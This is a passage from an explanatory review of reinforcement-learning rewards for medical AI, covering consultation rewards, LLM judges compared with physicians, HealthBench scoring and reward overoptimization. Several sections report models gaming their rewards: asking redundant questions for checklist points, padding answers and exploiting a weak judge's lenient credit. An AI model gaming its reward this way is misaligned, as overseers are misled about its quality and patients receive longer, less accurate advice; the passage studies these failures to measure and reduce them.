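Baichuan-M3's training divides a consultation into four stages, each with its own reward:

1. questioning the patient
2. listing the possible diagnoses
3. choosing laboratory tests and scans
4. giving a final diagnosis

Each stage starts from the full conversation so far and a new instruction. Between stages, a verifier scores the model's work, and only work that reaches a threshold goes on to the next stage. A poor choice of tests therefore lowers the reward for choosing tests, not the reward for the earlier questions. This quality gate also keeps the model from learning to diagnose from a useless history. But in real use the model can't discard a poor history, and this training gives it little practice in repairing one.

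Within the first stage, all the questions would still share one reward, based largely on a checklist of facts to collect. The developers found that models hacked such rewards by asking redundant questions. An extra question may pick up another checklist point, and it costs nothing if it doesn't. Their remedy, called SPAR, gives each step its own advantage, where a step is one message from the patient and the doctor model's reply:

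A = (γ·R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for the whole conversation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards before any penalties. γ is 1 for a faultless step. A verifier lowers it to about 0.1 for a serious fault, such as repetition, and to about 0.9 for a minor one, such as stiff phrasing.

Suppose four consultations with the same patient earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so that μ is 0.65 and σ is 0.112. The steps of the best consultation then get these advantages:

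| Step | γ | γ·R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless question | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Stiffly worded question | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Repeated question | 0.1 | 0.08 | −5.10 |

Training reinforces the rest of the consultation but strongly discourages the repeated question. Leaving the penalties out of μ matters when all four consultations contain a repetition. If the penalties also lowered μ, a repeated question could score close to the group's average, and training would barely discourage it.

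Late in training, when the consultations in a group score almost the same, the formula can penalise minor faults heavily. With rewards of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, σ is 0.007, and a stiffly worded question in the best consultation gets an advantage of about −10, twice the penalty for the repeated question in the table. The developers welcome this as a curriculum that corrects serious faults first and style later, but it could also make training put too much weight on wording.

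SPAR also solves only part of the credit assignment problem, because it singles out faults but not helpful questions. The question about the blood pressure pill and the one about insect bites would both get 1.34.

The developers compared three rewards. With one reward for the whole consultation, the checklist score rose but the model repeated itself more. Adding a penalty for repetition reduced the repetition, but GPT-5 rated the questioning as much less logical, probably because the penalty also applied to good questions. SPAR reduced repetition while keeping the questioning logical.

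### ScanBench and the physicians' scores

The developers tested Baichuan-M3 on ScanBench, their own set of 303 cases. The model questions a simulated patient, and GPT-4.1 checks how many of about 29 listed facts the model obtained. The model then chooses from 38 kinds of test and names the disease. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis, ahead of every other model tested and of a group of hospital physicians with at least five years' experience.

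The gap was widest in questioning, where GPT-5.2 came second with 62.5 and the physicians scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-M3. On questions about danger signs, the physicians scored 40.1 and Baichuan-M3 75.8.

These scores do not show that Baichuan-M3 takes better histories than doctors do in practice. Nearly half of the listed facts are supplementary, and a doctor already confident of the diagnosis has little reason to ask about them. Baichuan-M3 had also trained on checklists and simulated patients, while the physicians were used to real ones. The low score on danger signs is harder to dismiss, because missing one can be serious.

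The same company built the training environment and the test, so it is unknown how much of the lead would remain with another simulator or with real patients. It is also unknown whether obtaining more of the listed facts improves care.

Chen and colleagues tested the older Baichuan-M2 in their own environment. It gathered evidence almost as well as the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but used it less well. The tests it requested covered 65.6% of the patients' abnormal results, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it named the right category of disease in only 29.4% of cases, compared with 40.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

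### One reward for the whole visit

Liévin and colleagues point out that rewarding separate stages, as Baichuan-M3's developers do, makes training more manageable but does not optimise the visit as a whole. They therefore give one reward for a complete visit of up to 60 turns, and leave GRPO to work out which behaviour helped by comparing several visits with the same patient. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases. At the end of each visit, the model submits a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the visit with the correct diagnosis to hand:

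r = 3 · (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history + 1/9 communication + 1/9 notes + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each quality has a score between 0 and 1. The penalties include 3 points for a contraindicated action (one that is unsafe for the patient) and 2 for inventing clinical information, with the total penalty capped at 3. A visit that scores 0.8 on every quality earns 2.4. If the model also prescribes opioids to a patient who is hiding an addiction, the reward drops to −0.6.

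Long visits also lose points, from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. Without this penalty, the model asked about as many symptoms as it could, much as Baichuan-M3 asked redundant questions. Raising the history score from its minimum to its maximum adds only 0.33, so a better history cannot offset the penalty for a 40-turn visit. The median visit still grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training.

In 5,000 of the training cases, the patient withholds a decisive fact, as the woman taking lisinopril does. In another 2,583, the patient is actively difficult, for example playing down a heart attack or refusing to go to hospital. The table shows how often the model failed on 200 new cases with actively difficult patients.

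| Failure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Missed a danger sign | 45.5 | 31.5 |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The first two improvements are substantial, though the trained model still missed a danger sign in nearly a third of cases. The other two differences could be due to chance. All four figures come from the same automatic marking that supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues found that their automatic marking tends to favour the trained model.

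Clinicians provide better evidence. They compared 97 pairs of simulated visits without knowing which model was which, and preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs. They preferred it for the completeness of its questioning in 90.7%, for its diagnosis in 66.0%, and for the safety of its plan in 42.3%. They saw no difference in safety in 54.6%.

On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside test, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0% respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant. The evidence that this training makes a model more thorough is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves diagnosis.

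### Rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what happens when the reward depends only on the final decision and the number of questions. They used small artificial tasks in which a program answers the questions and the best possible sequence of questions can be calculated exactly. Their outcome reward is

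R = U − 0.03n

where U is the value of the final decision for that patient and n is the number of questions. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81.

A second version, called a dense reward, adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the patient's state. After each answer, a program recalculates the probability of each possible state, and the bonus is λ times the fall in entropy, which measures this uncertainty. For example, if an answer raises the chance of an emergency from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. At λ = 0.2, the bonus is about 0.07, and the penalty for asking the question is 0.03. A repeated question incurs the same penalty but receives no bonus.

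The table shows their results for emergency diagnosis with a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. All scores use the outcome reward, without the bonus.

| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward and bonus | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

The best possible policy asks 3.9 questions. The outcome reward raised the average score partly by teaching the model to ask fewer questions. The model's score on high-risk cases fell, but there were only two such cases, so this is weak evidence. The 35 moderate-risk cases are more informative. The model came close to the best possible result in at least one of 12 attempts on 38% of them with the outcome reward and on 67% with the bonus.

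In Murphy and Saenz's method, the bonuses are successive falls in entropy, so they add up to the total fall over the conversation. GRPO then applies that total to the whole dialogue, so the method does not credit each question separately, although Murphy and Saenz call it credit assignment. The model is rewarded for ending up less uncertain, but a useless question in a good dialogue is still reinforced.

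The size of the bonus also needs tuning. In a task on blood thinner dosing, where the best policy asks roughly 2.8 questions, the model asked 1.2 at λ = 0.03, 2.7 at λ = 0.1 and 4.1 at λ = 0.2. The bonus did not always protect high-risk patients. In a third task, on repeat prescriptions, the model had already learned careful questioning by imitation. Training on the outcome reward raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its score on seven high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. With the bonus, that score still fell to 0.043.

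Visits became longer during training in ResidencyRL and shorter in Murphy and Saenz's work. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. In ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues give points for a complete history and do not penalise length before 30 turns, whereas Murphy and Saenz penalise every question. The entropy bonus would be hard to use in ResidencyRL because it requires known probabilities for every finding, which a free conversation does not provide.

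### Choosing tests and counting their cost

It is easier to put a price on a medical test than on a question. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. One language model acts as both a hypothesis agent and a decision agent. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and states how confident it is, and the decision agent then either requests a test or gives a diagnosis.

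The decision agent gets a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, minus the cost of the tests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the hypothesis agent to name the disease, and a separate reward trains its confidence c. Before rescaling, this reward is log c if the hypothesis is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. A right answer gets −0.11 at 90% confidence and −0.51 at 60%, while a wrong one gets −2.30 and −0.92. The hypothesis agent earns the most on average when it states its true chance of being right, which helps the decision agent judge whether another test is worthwhile.

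| System | Average accuracy over the four diseases (%) | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, untrained | 64.5 | $1,522 |
| Trained without the cost of tests | 82.3 | $1,428 |
| Trained with the cost of tests | 81.3 | $1,296 |
| Same base model, fine-tuned and given every result | 92.8 | $3,793 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to diagnose. Including the cost of tests in the reward saved a further $132 per patient but lowered accuracy by one point. The trained system was still 11.5 points less accurate than the model that saw every result, and some of those extra errors could cost far more than was saved on tests. The reward treats all wrong diagnoses alike, whether they are harmless or delay urgent surgery.

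Real records also limit what such a system can learn. If the patient's doctors never ordered a test, the environment reports the result as unavailable. Chen and colleagues note that a model can use these gaps as clues. A missing pancreas test, for example, may mean that the doctors did not suspect pancreatitis. Their own environment fills the gaps with results predicted by a small trained model, but that model recognised only 76.9% of abnormal results in their tests. A doctor model that orders the right test may therefore receive a falsely normal result and lose reward for relying on it.

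## Do the rewards agree with physicians and with patient care?

Rewards for consultations, checklists and single claims mostly depend on a language model's judgements. If physicians would have judged differently, training reinforces the wrong behaviour even before the policy learns to exploit the judge.

### Judges compared with physicians

To test a judge, researchers have it mark the same answers against the same criteria as physicians and compare the marks. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because good answers meet most criteria. If physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a judge that marks everything as met agrees with them 90% of the time without reading anything. Macro F1 avoids this by giving the two possible verdicts equal weight:

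macro F1 = ½ · (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met")

The judge that marks everything as met gets 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of how well models summarise medical research, reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, using OpenAI's collection of 29,511 judgements, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. Gemma scored 0.698, while physicians compared with each other in the same way scored 0.672, so Gemma agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed among themselves.

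That comparison covers only 34 general criteria, which HealthBench applies to many conversations. Nearly every HealthBench criterion applies to only one conversation and may concern a particular drug or dose. A judge could match physicians on the general criteria and do worse on the specific ones, which provide most of the reward.

### What "as good as physicians" means

Physicians disagree often, so matching their agreement can be a low bar. MOOVE is a platform where clinicians compare two models' answers to difficult cases. At least two clinicians reviewed each of 1,325 pairs, and they were unanimous on only 576. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measure such agreement with Cohen's κ:

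κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree 70% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%, have a κ of 0.4. Across all the MOOVE pairs, two clinicians had a κ of 0.22.

Clinicians also compared the answers on five separate qualities. The table shows κ for the pairs with a unanimous overall verdict, with Gemma as the judge.

| Quality | Judge and one clinician | Two clinicians |
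|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit to the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Clinicians agreed with each other least about safety, and the judge's agreement with individual clinicians was about a third lower than that. *MeditronFO* describes the judge's agreement on safety as close to the clinicians' own, but it uses a figure of 0.31 from only 148 pairs, apparently those on which the clinicians agreed about safety.

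Average agreement can also hide failures on rare, dangerous cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts concern a missed emergency. A judge that gets all 20 wrong loses only two percentage points of agreement, but training on its verdicts would not penalise the policy for missing an emergency. Physicians' errors are also more varied than a judge's. One physician may be too strict about dosing and another too lenient, and these errors partly cancel out over many ratings, while a single judge can repeat the same mistake throughout training.

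### Changing the judge

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also measured how much a HealthBench score depends on the judge. They had two judges mark the same answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores for that model.

| Judge | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
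| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers on HealthBench Hard, so the 16-point gap between their scores must come from the judges. Comparing Gemma with GPT-4.1 is less direct, because GPT-4.1 graded a different set of answers by the same model. Still, Gemma seems more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for single conversations and stricter on the general ones.

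GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it would produce the same policy if a judge gave every answer seven extra points. Leniency that varies by criterion does not cancel out in this way. For example, a judge that is lenient about specific facts could rank a vague answer above a precise one that fails a general criterion, while another judge would reverse the order.

Gumus found that two judges agreed on 94% of verdicts, but much of their disagreement concerned a single penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and this changed the ranking of the models. He also gave a judge empty answers, which should meet no criterion. In 14 of 30 cases, the judge marked the empty answer as a refusal and applied a penalty. This stopped when he reworded the criterion. Developers could easily run this check on any checklist before using it as a reward.

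### What physicians changed for Japan

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will give bad rewards if the criteria are wrong for the patient. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. GPT-5.5 proposed changes, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The changes included:

- the emergency number, for example from Brazil's 192 to Japan's 119
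- the stages of high blood pressure, from an American guideline to a Japanese one
- the drug used to cover a pause in warfarin treatment, from enoxaparin to unfractionated heparin

The specialists accepted most of GPT-5.5's proposals and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. But GPT-5.5 was told not to add, delete or reweight criteria, so the physicians made those decisions. The final version drops 18 criteria, adds 10 and changes the weights of 14.

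In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 told a user with chest pain to call 119 and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.84 on the Japanese checklist but 0.51 on a plain translation of the original, which required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised the answer for not recommending aspirin. Of 54 answers from 18 models, 48 met the Japanese criterion about calling an ambulance and none met the translated one. Used as a reward, the translated criterion would have given no training signal while every answer failed it. If an answer had happened to include the Brazilian number, training would have reinforced that answer.

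Across the 18 models, the average score rose by only 0.027 with the Japanese version, and the ranking stayed much the same. But when Hisada and colleagues marked identical answers with both versions, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria. It also changed for 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, which shows how inconsistent the judge was. A translated checklist may therefore be adequate for ranking models but not for training them, because training depends on the scores of individual answers.

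More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Another checklist gave 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice. Rubrics written by experts therefore still need to be checked for contradictions.

Hisada and colleagues report that their best judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, reached an F1 of 0.851, while two physicians compared with each other reached 0.756. This comparison favours the judge because they scored it against the final labels, which the team set after settling the physicians' disagreements, but compared the physicians with each other before those disagreements were settled. If two physicians each match the final label 86% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree with each other only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time,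 close to the 75.6% in the study. The judge is therefore probably about as accurate as one physician.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest agreement of the nine judge set-ups that Hisada and colleagues tried, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with MOOVE's clinicians less than any open model did. These models may be worse at the task, or they may detect faults that physicians overlook.

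### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on questions like those clinicians ask. Its tasks cover care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. Physicians wrote the conversations and the criteria, and several rounds of physician review settled disagreements. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, so the average score does not show how well a model would do on a typical working day.

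The published scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and estimated how much length alone raised the score. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. For every 500 characters beyond that, the correction subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

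The correction can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904 characters. After the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

Longer answers may also explain some gains from medical training. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4 to 49.3. Its answers also grew by about 1,800 characters. The team corrected for length at 1.47 points per 500 characters, which left a gain of 4.6. But that is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional. Its rate for HealthBench is 2.99, which would subtract 10.8 points, more than the entire gain. OpenAI's rate may not be right for another model and judge, but the gain in quality is much less certain than the raw scores suggest.

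OpenAI also had physicians answer the tasks in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. A chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* shows that they scored 43.7 points, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that adds medical search. These physicians earned less than half the points, which is odd because other physicians wrote the criteria. Some of the answers may have been poor. The criteria may also require more than a physician would normally write to a colleague, in which case the test partly measures unnecessary thoroughness.

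### High scores after training on checklists

Some models, such as HuatuoGPT-3, are trained on checklists, the same format HealthBench uses for grading. A high score on new conversations is still informative, because the model cannot have memorised them. But the score does not show whether the model has improved its medical judgement or learned what checklist writers tend to ask for.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models to imitate another model's answers, without using a reward. Completeness, one component of the checklist score, improved most, rising by 19 to 32 points on four of the models. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the same four, and communication got worse on four of the six. Even training without checklists can therefore raise a checklist score mainly by making answers cover more.

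A test is more convincing if it has a different form from the reward. A model trained on checklists, for example, could be tested with an exam or a blinded comparison in which clinicians choose between whole answers. It also helps if different people design the test and the reward. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback both informs how ChatGPT answers and becomes criteria for evaluating it. A model developed this way should do well by those physicians' standards, but physicians elsewhere may have different ones, as the Japanese adaptation shows.

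### Clinicians as readers

LLaMA-Clinic, a 13-billion-parameter model that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note, was an early test of feedback training with blinded physicians. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then with AI feedback using DPO. In each preference pair, the preferred note came from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the rejected one from the model itself. No judge compared the two, so this stage resembled imitation more than feedback. Physicians then chose between the model's own notes for two more rounds of DPO.

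Three physicians rated the accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use of notes for 40 consultations, without knowing whether a physician, LLaMA-Clinic or Gemini had written them. For LLaMA-Clinic, 90.4% of the ratings were "acceptable" or better. In the diagnosis and plan section, its notes scored 0.1 points out of 5 higher than the physicians' for readiness. Gemini's notes had the highest average on all three qualities.

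LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored slightly lower than the physicians' notes for accuracy but higher for readiness. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may accept small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. If so, a reward model trained on such preferences would learn not to penalise those errors. The errors in this study seem to have been minor. One physician checked the 31 LLaMA-Clinic notes he had marked down for accuracy or completeness and expected none of them to cause harm.

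The study does not show what the feedback contributed, because the physicians did not rate notes from the model before feedback training. Two of three reviewers noticed fewer invented facts after the first round of physician preferences, but this was an impression they formed without a blinded comparison. Isolating the effect of a reward requires comparing outputs from models that differ only in that reward, or at least from the same model before and after training.

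| Evaluation | What clinicians compared | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues (consultations) | The same model before and after training | The reward and the simulated patients together |
| Xie and colleagues (explanations of medical reports) | The same kind of model with different training | The choice of reward |
| Wang and colleagues (LLaMA-Clinic) | The model, its teacher and physicians | The finished model |
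| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | A new model, older models and physicians | The finished product |

The results of both studies that can test the training favour it, though Liévin and colleagues' clinicians saw clearer gains in thoroughness than in safety. Xie and colleagues' study comes closer to testing the reward itself, because one of the methods it compared was training on a judge's overall score.

For imaging reports, the evidence from readers is weaker. Hein and colleagues checked only three cases, too few to choose between two rewards. In ReXVal, radiologists counted errors in reports, but their counts test the scores, not the models trained on them. A better study would show radiologists the image and two reports, one the model wrote before training and one it wrote after, and ask them to count the errors that could change treatment. Because they would see the image, they could also credit a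 finding that the reference report had missed.

### From good answers to better care

The largest recent comparison with physicians' answers tested a finished product, GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users of ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had reviewed 3,500 answers to representative health conversations, written by GPT-5.5 Instant, older models, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant highest on every criterion, including accuracy, and found that it missed fewer danger signs than the physicians who wrote answers. OpenAI does not report whether the panel knew who had written each answer.

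The order is reversed on HealthBench Professional. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, below the physicians' 43.7. The two tests use different questions, so both results can be true, but they show that whether a model is "better than physicians" depends heavily on the task and the scoring method.

Testing in actual use comes closer to patient care. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that OpenAI had clinicians try ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its release, and they rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts once, about 28 fell short. OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT's health answers automatically, and the share with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Neither figure measures whether patients got the right treatment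 or recovered sooner.

Few studies could answer such questions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of those, 208 were observational and 84 were randomised trials. For work on safety guardrails, the share with such a design was 0.7%.

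Trials also tend to test old models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before the trial was published, and 62% of the trials that named a model tested a discontinued one. Slow research does not seem to be the main reason. Among studies of models still under development, trials used models about as recent as other studies did, though this group included only 22 trials. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version, so readers cannot look up how its developers trained it.

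Even a good trial usually compares care with an AI product to care without it. The result reflects the combined effect of the base model, the training, the search tools, the interface and how doctors use the product. That may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy it, but a developer can't use the result to decide whether to base rewards on claims or checklists. Testing the reward would require randomly assigning patients or clinicians to two versions of one model that differ only in their reward, then comparing outcomes such as missed diagnoses or harmful prescriptions. Developers could apply the findings about the reward to newer models even after the tested model was out of date.

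## Why can the reward rise while the answers get worse?

Training pushes a policy towards outputs that score well, including unusual ones on which the score is least reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes during this process. Their work was not about medicine, but later teams found similar patterns in models trained on medical checklists.

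### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring true quality throughout training would have required many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to track the answers' true quality.

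The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is gone when d reaches 7.4. Beyond that point the policy is worse than before training.

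Picking the highest-scoring answers also picks those that the reward model happens to overrate, so part of any high score is luck. Gao and colleagues show that simple random errors of this kind make the score overstate the improvement but do not make the answers worse. They attribute the decline in answer quality mainly to systematic errors on unfamiliar outputs. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were consistently better may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

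More comparisons delay the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the start brings no gain that the data can support. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments on general prompts closely. If it also holds in medicine, a few thousand extra rankings from doctors would not let developers optimise much harder.

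Checklist rewards can produce the same rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical checklists from *RubricHub*, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in leniency between the judges can't explain this, because the two scores would then have risen and fallen together.

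### When the judge is wrong

A checklist reward can mislead when the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or when the checklist omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts with RubricHub checklists. One run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and another used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one.

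A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers for evaluation but was not used in training. In a test before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

The team looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

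exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. During training, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. It climbed about as much under the weak judge for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

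The rate can climb even if the policy gets no better at exploiting the judge's mistakes. Suppose 12 of the 20 points are real improvements and 8 are mistakes by the judge, a rate of 40%. If the real improvements later shrink to 4 points while the mistakes stay at 8, the rate rises to 67% (8 of 12).

HealthBench scores are better evidence that quality fell. When the model was trained against the weak judge, its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7. With the strong judge, it peaked at 31.9 and ended at 31.6. The model therefore lost about a fifth of its gain by training too long against the weak judge, but it still scored higher than at the start.

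Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, from these runs and two on science questions, into three kinds of error. The examples here are illustrative and concern the six-week-old baby with a fever:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion requires the answer to recommend urgent care and warn against aspirin, and the judge accepts an answer that only recommends urgent care.
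- **Reading in what is missing (34.6%).** The criterion requires an explanation of why fever is dangerous at this age, and the judge infers one from the advice to see a doctor.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires the temperature that counts as a fever, and the judge accepts general advice about using a thermometer.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately produces reward hacking by building known biases into the judge.

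### When the judge is right but the answers are worse

In the strong judge's run, most of the marks were correct, but the panel's preference still depended on whether it saw the checklist. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, and the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist, both on RubricHub's test prompts and on HealthBench.

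| Quality | RubricHub, before → after training | HealthBench, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The harm was much smaller on HealthBench. Among prompts with a clear winner both with and without the checklist, the panel judging without it preferred the untrained policy 57% of the time.

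On RubricHub's prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which could explain much of the fall in factual correctness. The rating scale counts errors per answer, so an answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3. A model that is wrong in one claim out of 20 makes one error in an answer with 20 claims and three in an answer with 60. Answers that met more of the criteria that require content contained more false claims than other answers to the same prompt, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model may therefore be no less accurate per claim than before training, although a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements.

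The panel's instructions also favoured the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but the 78.4% partly reflects that instruction.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, got an even worse result with the same starting model and medical prompts but a different training judge. They had GPT-5.4 compare answers from before and after training, using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues. The trained model won 3.1% of comparisons on RubricHub and 7.1% on HealthBench. Its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and their rating for factual correctness fell from 4.90 to 3.77.

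In one example, a user asks whether allergies can cause coughing and which cough medicine would help. The trained model replies reasonably and ends with "Stay well!". It then lists emergency symptoms, answers again in more detail, signs off again and starts a third version. Hein and colleagues' X-ray model became similarly repetitive after training with GREEN.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

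*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with newer models and a different way of measuring harm. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical checklists and gave it two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for both scores.

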